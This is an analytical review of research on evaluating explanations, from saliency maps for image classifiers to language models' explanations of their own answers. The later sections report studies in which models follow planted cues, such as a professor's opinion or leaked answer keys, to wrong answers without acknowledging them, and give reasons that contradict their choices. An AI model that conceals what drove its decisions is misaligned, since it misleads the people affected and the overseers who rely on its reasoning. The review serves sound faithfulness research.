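Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues then compared the methods' usefulness with their scores on a deletion test and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the least useful methods were among the best on deletion.

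They suspect that saliency maps fail on the foxes because the maps show which parts of a photo the network used but not what it detected there. Someone who learns that a network relies on snow in the background can apply this to the next photo, but learning that it relies on a fox's ears doesn't tell them which ear shape indicates which fox. Consistent with this, the maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just three tasks and they also differed in other ways.

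### All three kinds of measure in one study

These experiments used image classifiers that are now old, but researchers still use many of the same explanation methods. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to ratings, performance and formal scores together. They randomly assigned 166 graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photos with saliency maps, estimated the percentage of such photos that the network classifies correctly, and then predicted which of six further photos it would get right.

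| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error of the estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM led to the best estimates. It also led to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but not significantly fewer than guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation was best on four of the seven formal scores. Kares and colleagues conclude that the three families of measures disagree.

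The formal scores also disagree with each other. Guided backpropagation was clearly best on deletion and worst on insertion, though both tests are supposed to measure accuracy. Kares and colleagues suggest it may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most, but they call the evidence inconclusive. Given its insertion score, even this tentative recommendation seems too strong. The differences in people's performance were also small. With any of the maps, people predicted the network's output only somewhat better than by guessing.

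Kares and colleagues also checked whether maps with better formal scores led to better estimates within each group. Of the 21 combinations of method and score, 12 showed a significant relationship. In five of these, a better score went with a better estimate, and in seven it went with a worse one. Deletion and overlap with boxes were the only scores whose significant relationships were all in the expected direction. However, every participant saw the same 12 kinds of object, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between objects. If people simply find it harder to guess the network's success rate with some objects, any score that happens to be high for those objects will appear to go with worse estimates. Twelve kinds of object are too few to rule this out, so none of the significant relationships deserves much weight.

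### A comparison on text

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) found closer agreement between formal scores and performance. It tested three methods of explaining the outputs of three programs that try to tell ChatGPT's writing from a person's. SHAP and LIME scored individual words, and Anchor gave if-then rules. In a four-phase forward simulation modelled on Hase and Bansal's, 36 students and researchers predicted a detector's output before and after they saw explanations from one of these methods.

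| | Pointing game | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after | "I understand why", from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.69 | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 0.59 | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| LIME | 0.55 | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |

This pointing game used documents that combined human and machine sentences. A method scored a hit if its top word came from a sentence whose source, human or machine, matched the detector's output. SHAP did best on this test and in the simulation, and LIME did worst on both, yet participants rated LIME the most useful. Their predictions were significantly less accurate with LIME (p = 0.006), while the small gains with SHAP and Anchor were not significant.

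Schoenegger and colleagues stress that good formal scores did not translate into useful explanations. That is true of the size of the gains, but both measures ranked the methods in the same order, and only the ratings disagreed. LIME's display shows only ten words, while SHAP's marks the whole text. The shorter display may have been more appealing, but it may also have left out what people needed, so the study can't show that LIME's lower accuracy caused the worse predictions.

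### Why comparing methods can't isolate accuracy

The same difficulty affects every study that compares existing methods, because their maps look different. Grad-CAM produces smooth coloured patches, LIME cuts out sections of the photo, and guided backpropagation draws grainy outlines. Kares and colleagues displayed the maps in the usual way, with the photo clearly visible under Grad-CAM, faintly visible under LIME and absent from guided backpropagation. They placed the original photo above every map to reduce the effect of this difference, but if people still do better with Grad-CAM, the reason could be its accuracy, its smoothness or the photo underneath.

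These differences can also hide a benefit of accuracy. Suppose one method's maps are more accurate than another's, which gives readers 5 more correct predictions in 100, but are so speckled that readers also make 5 fewer. The two methods tie, and the correlation between accuracy and performance is zero, although accuracy helped. If the speckling removed more than 5 correct predictions, the correlation could be negative.

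Photographs add another problem because participants can use their own knowledge to judge them. A participant who recognises a lorikeet can tell that the label "lorikeet" is right without looking at the heatmap. If most answers come from looking at the photo, the quality of the heatmap can have little effect on performance. Müller and colleagues cite Nguyen's study and an earlier one in which performance seemed not to depend on whether the maps marked relevant areas.

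Agreement is also hard to judge when a study compares few methods. With six methods, as in each of Colin and colleagues' tasks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so researchers could easily miss a fairly strong relationship. With three methods, two unrelated measures will rank the same method first a third of the time.

Performance scores don't always agree with each other, either. Across the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested, the scores for the husky and leaf tasks have a correlation of only about 0.2, so a formal score could hardly match performance on both. Noise explains some of the disagreement, because each score comes from about 30 people, but the two tasks probably also measure different things.

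If the correlation is missing, then, someone choosing among these methods for such a task shouldn't rely on the deletion score. But a missing correlation doesn't show that explanation accuracy makes no difference to people. To test that, researchers have to vary the accuracy and keep everything else the same.

### Setting the accuracy in advance

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the accuracy of explanations at four levels and measured forward simulation in 200 people. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones and measured joint decisions with the AI, which also depend on trust.

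The researchers used curves that meant nothing to the participants instead of photographs. Each curve had 200 points and wandered up and down at random. The researchers added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) in a randomly placed stretch of 30 points. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye. There was no real AI. The researchers defined its output as the class they had built into the curve, so they knew the correct explanation exactly.

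A heatmap over the curve marked the stretch that decided the class. It didn't show whether that stretch held a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve there to work out the rule. To make an explanation less accurate, the researchers slid the marked stretch sideways before drawing the heatmap. At 70% accuracy, for example, the marked stretch covered 21 of the 30 relevant points and 9 irrelevant ones beside them. The colours, smoothness and amount of highlighting stayed the same.

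Each participant saw only one level of accuracy. In 20 training trials, they predicted the class and then learned the AI's answer. In 20 test trials, they still saw the heatmap but got no feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Explanation accuracy | Participants | Correct predictions in the test | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
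| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether predictions had become significantly worse. They also tested whether they could rule out a fall in accuracy of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 trials.

| Comparison | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) | Conclusion |
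|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | Worse |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | Worse |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) | Worse |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 (−7.0 to 3.2) | No fall of 10 points or more |

This is the best evidence so far that explanation accuracy affects how well people can predict a system. Only the position of the highlighting changed, so differences in appearance can't explain the fall at 70%.

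The comparison between 85% and 100% accuracy leaves open whether a small loss of accuracy matters. The data are compatible with no effect and with a fall of nearly 15 points. The samples were too small because the researchers had planned for scores with a standard deviation of about 17, but with fully accurate explanations it was almost 24. This is unfortunate because they consider gaps of this size plausible between real explanation methods.

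Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold between 70% and 100% accuracy, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler reading is that scores had almost fallen to the level of guessing. At 70% accuracy, people scored only 4.4 points above that level. A further fall of 10 points would have made them worse than guessing, so ruling it out is weak evidence for a threshold. The first two reductions in accuracy lowered scores by about 7 and 8 points, which fits a steady decline that levels off near guessing just as well as it fits a threshold.

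It is also unclear whether the less accurate heatmaps misled people or just didn't help them, because every group saw some explanation. A group without heatmaps would have shown how well people do with only the curves.

The percentages don't transfer directly to other measures. Here, 70% means that every explanation was slightly off. A real method with the same average overlap might instead mark exactly the right place in 70% of cases and a useless one in the rest, and people might learn the rule from the good cases. Deletion scores are on a different scale, and Baer and colleagues chose overlap partly because they could not have set a deletion score to exact levels.

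### Accurate predictions and the wrong pattern

Fully accurate explanations helped only some participants. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others scored close to chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% accurate, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower accuracy mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 good predictors with fully accurate explanations, 12 correctly mentioned local peaks or valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 named no pattern. Luck can't explain the other 11 participants' scores, because a person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. On average, guessing would produce fewer than one such score in the whole group.

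These participants may have learned to match the shape under the highlighting to a class without understanding the rule. They may also have understood the rule but described it badly, since curves are hard to put into words. Baer and colleagues can't tell which, and treat this part of the study as exploratory. Either way, a high simulation score doesn't guarantee that people can say why the system decided as it did. Someone like Ana, who needs a reason she can challenge, would need a test in which participants also have to give the reason.

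At 85% accuracy, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern still got fewer than 16 trials right. They may have known what to look for but not always where, because the highlighting was slightly misplaced. Another 23 participants across the four groups described only the heatmap, not the curve, which suggests that some people didn't understand what the explanation was for.

### When ratings tracked performance

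Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from a common satisfaction scale. With fully accurate explanations, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. As accuracy dropped, ratings fell more slowly than performance. At full accuracy, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% accuracy, 40% and 37% agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the AI well.

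Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect performance only when explanations are fully accurate, and mainly among people who predict well. If so, ratings would be least informative when explanations contain errors or people predict poorly, which is when a designer most needs them.

Luck may explain why ratings did not track scores in the two least accurate groups. In a 20-trial test, guessing alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points, and these groups' scores had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5. Most of the differences between participants were therefore due to luck, and no rating could have tracked them. The group at 85% accuracy is stronger evidence that ratings and performance disagree, because its scores varied by more than luck would produce and most ratings still did not correlate with them. But with 51 people, a correlation near zero is uncertain by almost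 0.3 in either direction, so this group's true correlations could overlap with those at full accuracy.

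## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Suppose the lender replaces its score sheet with a language model that reads each application, makes the decision and writes the letter. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given what it has read and written so far, and it explains its own decision the same way. The explanation is usually fluent, so Ana will probably find it clear. But nothing in this procedure makes the explanation match what led the model to its decision, so the letter could give any reason that commonly goes with a refusal. Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, observe that such explanations tend to favour plausibility over faithfulness. A sincere tone is no better evidence of accuracy here than when people explain their own choices.

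An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Reasoning text, or chain of thought, comes before the answer, and the model reads it while composing the answer, so it can be part of the cause. This makes reasoning text, which reasoning models are trained to write at length, more promising as evidence of how the model decided. However, a model may still lean towards an answer from the start and write reasoning to fit. Reasoning text can also be harder to follow, and Nejadgholi and colleagues exclude it from their definition of an explanation because its main purpose isn't to communicate with a user.

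### Planting a cue in the prompt

The best-known accuracy test adds a cue that may change the model's answer, and checks whether the model mentions it. The lender could use this prompt:

> Decide whether to approve a loan for this applicant. Explain your reasoning, then answer "approve" or "refuse". The applicant has a steady income and a short account history. A Stanford professor who is an expert in consumer credit believes the answer is "refuse".

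The tester runs the prompt with and without the last sentence, which gives the professor's opinion. Suppose the model approves Ana without it but refuses her with it, and explains that her account history is too short to show that she can repay. The opinion is the only difference between the prompts, so it probably changed the decision. The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the opinion. If the model refused Ana both times, the test would show nothing, because the opinion had no visible effect.

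Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that they used cues such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

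Young gave similar cues to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and every cue pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the cued answer in about a third of the runs with a written cue, 10,276 times in all. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models' reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

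| Cue | Switches to the wrong answer | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by keywords and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
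| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they don't show that reasoning models became more open. Young's cues were more explicit, and DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is more informative because Young tested both in the same way.

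The rate in the first row may be low partly because some switches happened by chance. A sixth cue, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches from the same number of runs. If models switch to a given wrong answer about that often by chance, up to 29% of the 650 switches in the first row were unrelated to the cue, and the models were right not to mention it in those cases. In the last row, 186 switches would be only 6% of the total. Testers could run the plain prompt twice to measure how often models switch by chance.

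Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning text and in the final answer that a user would see. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and suppress it. That seems too strong, because the prompt required exactly one answer, and a model that replies with little more than a letter has no room to mention the cue. The gap still matters to the lender, because if Ana receives only the final answer, she may never learn about the professor, even when the reasoning text mentions him.

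### Language models as judges

Reading 10,276 reasoning texts by hand is expensive, so researchers usually use another language model to check whether each one acknowledges the cue. The result depends heavily on how they phrase the question. Suppose the lender's model writes, "The professor suggests refusing. The account history is indeed short, so I refuse." A keyword search would find the mention of the professor, but a judge model asked whether the conclusion depends on the professor's opinion may answer no, because the stated reason is the account history.

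Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of measuring faithfulness on the same 10,276 texts. The faithfulness rate was 74.4% using keywords alone, 82.6% using keywords followed by a vote of three language models on the remaining texts, and 69.7% using Claude Sonnet 4. The second and third methods differed most on the professor cue, where 883 texts passed the second method but failed the third, and only 2 did the reverse. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under keywords and voting but seventh under Claude.

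Young doesn't claim that any of the three standards is correct. The best choice depends on the reader. An auditor looking for improper influence may need only a mention, because that is enough to prompt an investigation. Ana needs the stricter standard, because a letter that mentions the professor in passing but gives her account history as the reason would still mislead her about what changed the decision.

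A judge can also misapply its own standard. Young checked the methods against each other but not against labels from people. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared their judge with their own labels, and the two agreed 80% of the time. But when the judge reported that a text acknowledged the cue, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. If all three figures come from the same sample, only about 16% of the texts acknowledged the cue, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers 84% of the time. Researchers should therefore report how many acknowledgements a judge finds and how many it reports wrongly, as Zaman and Srivastava did, and not just overall agreement.

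### What a missing cue leaves open

A cue test checks for only one kind of omission. The lender's model could mention the professor but misreport how it weighed income and account history. It could also leave him out and describe everything else correctly. A good result with one cue may not carry over to another. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

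Zaman and Srivastava object that cue tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation has many interacting steps, so any short explanation must leave most of them out. They tested three small models, and later two larger ones, with several other measures.

One of these measures was the chance that at least one of *k* responses to the same prompt mentions the cue. With the professor cue, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model at 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take such increases as evidence that the model had often left the cue out for brevity. But the chance always rises with more responses. If each response independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions him is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Ana would receive only one letter, so there would be a 90% chance that her explanation didn't mention him.

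They reply that if mentions were random, the chance of at least one would grow similarly for every cue with more attempts, whereas it barely rose for cues hidden in data tags or in black squares beside the answers. This doesn't rule out random mentions, because mentions of those cues may be very rare. If each response had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be only 1.6%.

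Their evidence from inside the models is stronger. They looked at responses that never mentioned the cue and measured whether the reasoning text carried some of its influence anyway. For Ana, the tester would save the reasoning text from the plain prompt and from the prompt with the professor, then swap them:

| Prompt | Reasoning text | Invented probability of "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | From the plain prompt | 0.2 |
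| With the professor | From the plain prompt | 0.5 |
| Plain | From the prompt with the professor | 0.6 |

The second row shows a direct effect of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, since only the prompt has changed. The third shows an indirect effect of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which comes through the reasoning text. In the three small models, the professor cue had a significant indirect effect on every set of questions. Zaman and Srivastava also translated the models' intermediate states into words. They found traces of the cue in texts that didn't mention it, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step.

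These results show that the reasoning helped to produce the decision, but that doesn't make it an adequate explanation. In the example, the professor led the model to write an argument about account history, and the argument then contributed to the refusal. Ana would see the argument but not what prompted it, and knowing that would change what she believes about the decision. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing cue doesn't prove the rest of the text false, but for someone who wants to contest a decision, such an omission can be as harmful as a false statement.

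### Editing the input

An explanation also implies how the model would treat other cases, so researchers can edit the input and see whether the model behaves as expected. If the lender's model refused Ana because of her short account history, it should be more likely to approve her with a long one. To test this, researchers change only the history and leave the professor in the prompt. If the model still refuses her, that is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a second factor that the explanation left out could also have led to the refusal.

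*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of a model contradicting its own explanation. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, this principle still required the car to continue, but the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

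### Predicting the model's other answers

Counterfactual simulatability turns this test into a measure of human performance, in which a reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to a related question. By the definitions in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, "I refused because the account history is too short" is fairly general because it suggests a prediction for any similar applicant with a longer history. If the model actually follows the professor, the explanation is imprecise because those predictions will be wrong. The paper found that language models' explanations had low precision and that precision did not correlate with plausibility, so explanations that people found convincing were no more likely to lead them to correct predictions.

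Mayne and colleagues report more favourable results for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about real records, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and also chose between outcomes in moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. They predicted each model's answer for a similar case, usually one that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

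NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that readers achieve when given explanations. If readers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, which correspond to gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations reduced readers' mistakes by about a third. Average scores by subject ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

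An explanation might help readers only because it describes how any sensible model would answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher in NSG, a significant difference for all five model families. This is good evidence that they contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it came from information that another model could supply, such as which symptoms usually suggest heart disease. A high NSG alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasons.

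The average also includes some serious failures. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. These failures were not generally concentrated on sensitive characteristics. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, rather than trying to conceal bias. The income results fit that view, but the dilemma with the swapped men and women is an exception.

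They present NSG partly as a replacement for cue tests, which they expect to become uninformative as better models stop following cues. Young's results suggest that cue tests are still informative for publicly available reasoning models, which followed written cues to wrong answers in about a third of runs. The two methods also have different uses. A lender can plant a cue to check for a particular improper influence it suspects, but it needs simulation to find out whether explanations generally help people anticipate decisions.

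### Simulated readers and real ones

All the readers in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, which can make thousands of predictions cheaply. A capable reader may ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. If the reader and the model under test each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the reader's own answers will match the model's 82% of the time. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that warns the simulated reader that the other model makes mistakes, so predicting the correct answer every time won't work. Measuring the reader's accuracy without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, is safer because it doesn't depend on the reader following instructions.

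*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared language models acting as readers with human readers. It used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, with follow-up questions that changed a word, a quantity or an assumption. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model reader and about 30 for a weaker one. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it.

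The accuracy of 28 human volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, this gain could easily be chance. Their confidence rose more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases, a convincing detail led participants to abandon a correct prediction. The paper concludes that explanations help both human and model readers, but its evidence that people became more confident is much stronger than its evidence that they understood more.

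Some of the model readers' larger gains may come from how the test scored them. They could decline to predict for lack of information. On one type of question, the weaker reader scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that declining counted as a mistake. An explanation could then raise the score just by leading the reader to guess instead of decline. On the questions that people also answered, a model reader's prediction matched the human's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Model readers can still help researchers compare explanations before a trial, but these results give little reason to use their gains to estimate people's gains.

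### Explanations as examples for a model

Explanations can also help a model do a task. In in-context learning, a model answers a new question using a few solved examples in the prompt, without further training. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of four models on six sets of questions. They gave the models six examples at a time, with explanations from the model itself, from another model or, where available, from people. Because this tests a model's performance, it doesn't show whether the explanations would help a person.

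Explanations from other models and from people were usually more useful than the model's own. On sarcasm recognition, for example, average accuracy was 58.7% with examples alone, 55.6% with the model's own explanations and 81.4% with explanations from o3-mini.

Dhaini and colleagues then asked whether a model's more faithful explanations were more useful to it. They scored faithfulness with two automatic measures. Compared with random explanations, the highest-scoring ones raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point with one measure and 0.9 with the other, while the lowest-scoring ones reduced it by 3.5 and 4.1 points. The benefit depends heavily on a single set of school mathematics problems. On the other five sets, the highest-scoring explanations by the first measure were worse than random ones by an average of 0.3 points. By the second measure, the highest-scoring explanations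 raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but the lowest-scoring ones raised it by 2.8.

These scores may also be weak evidence of the model's reasons. The examples were questions the model had originally got wrong, and the researchers asked it to explain the correct answer instead of the one it had given. For the second measure, a tester rewrites an explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer after reading it. In Ana's case, the tester would replace "too short" with "long enough" and see whether the model approved her. A model that accepts whatever it reads would pass every time, even if its original explanation was false.

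The two measures classified about half of the explanations differently. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat either measure as the truth about faithfulness. That advice is sound, but the amount of disagreement partly reflects the thresholds they chose. They counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful on the first measure. If half counted as faithful on the second, the measures would disagree on at least a quarter of the explanations, even if both ranked all of them in the same order.
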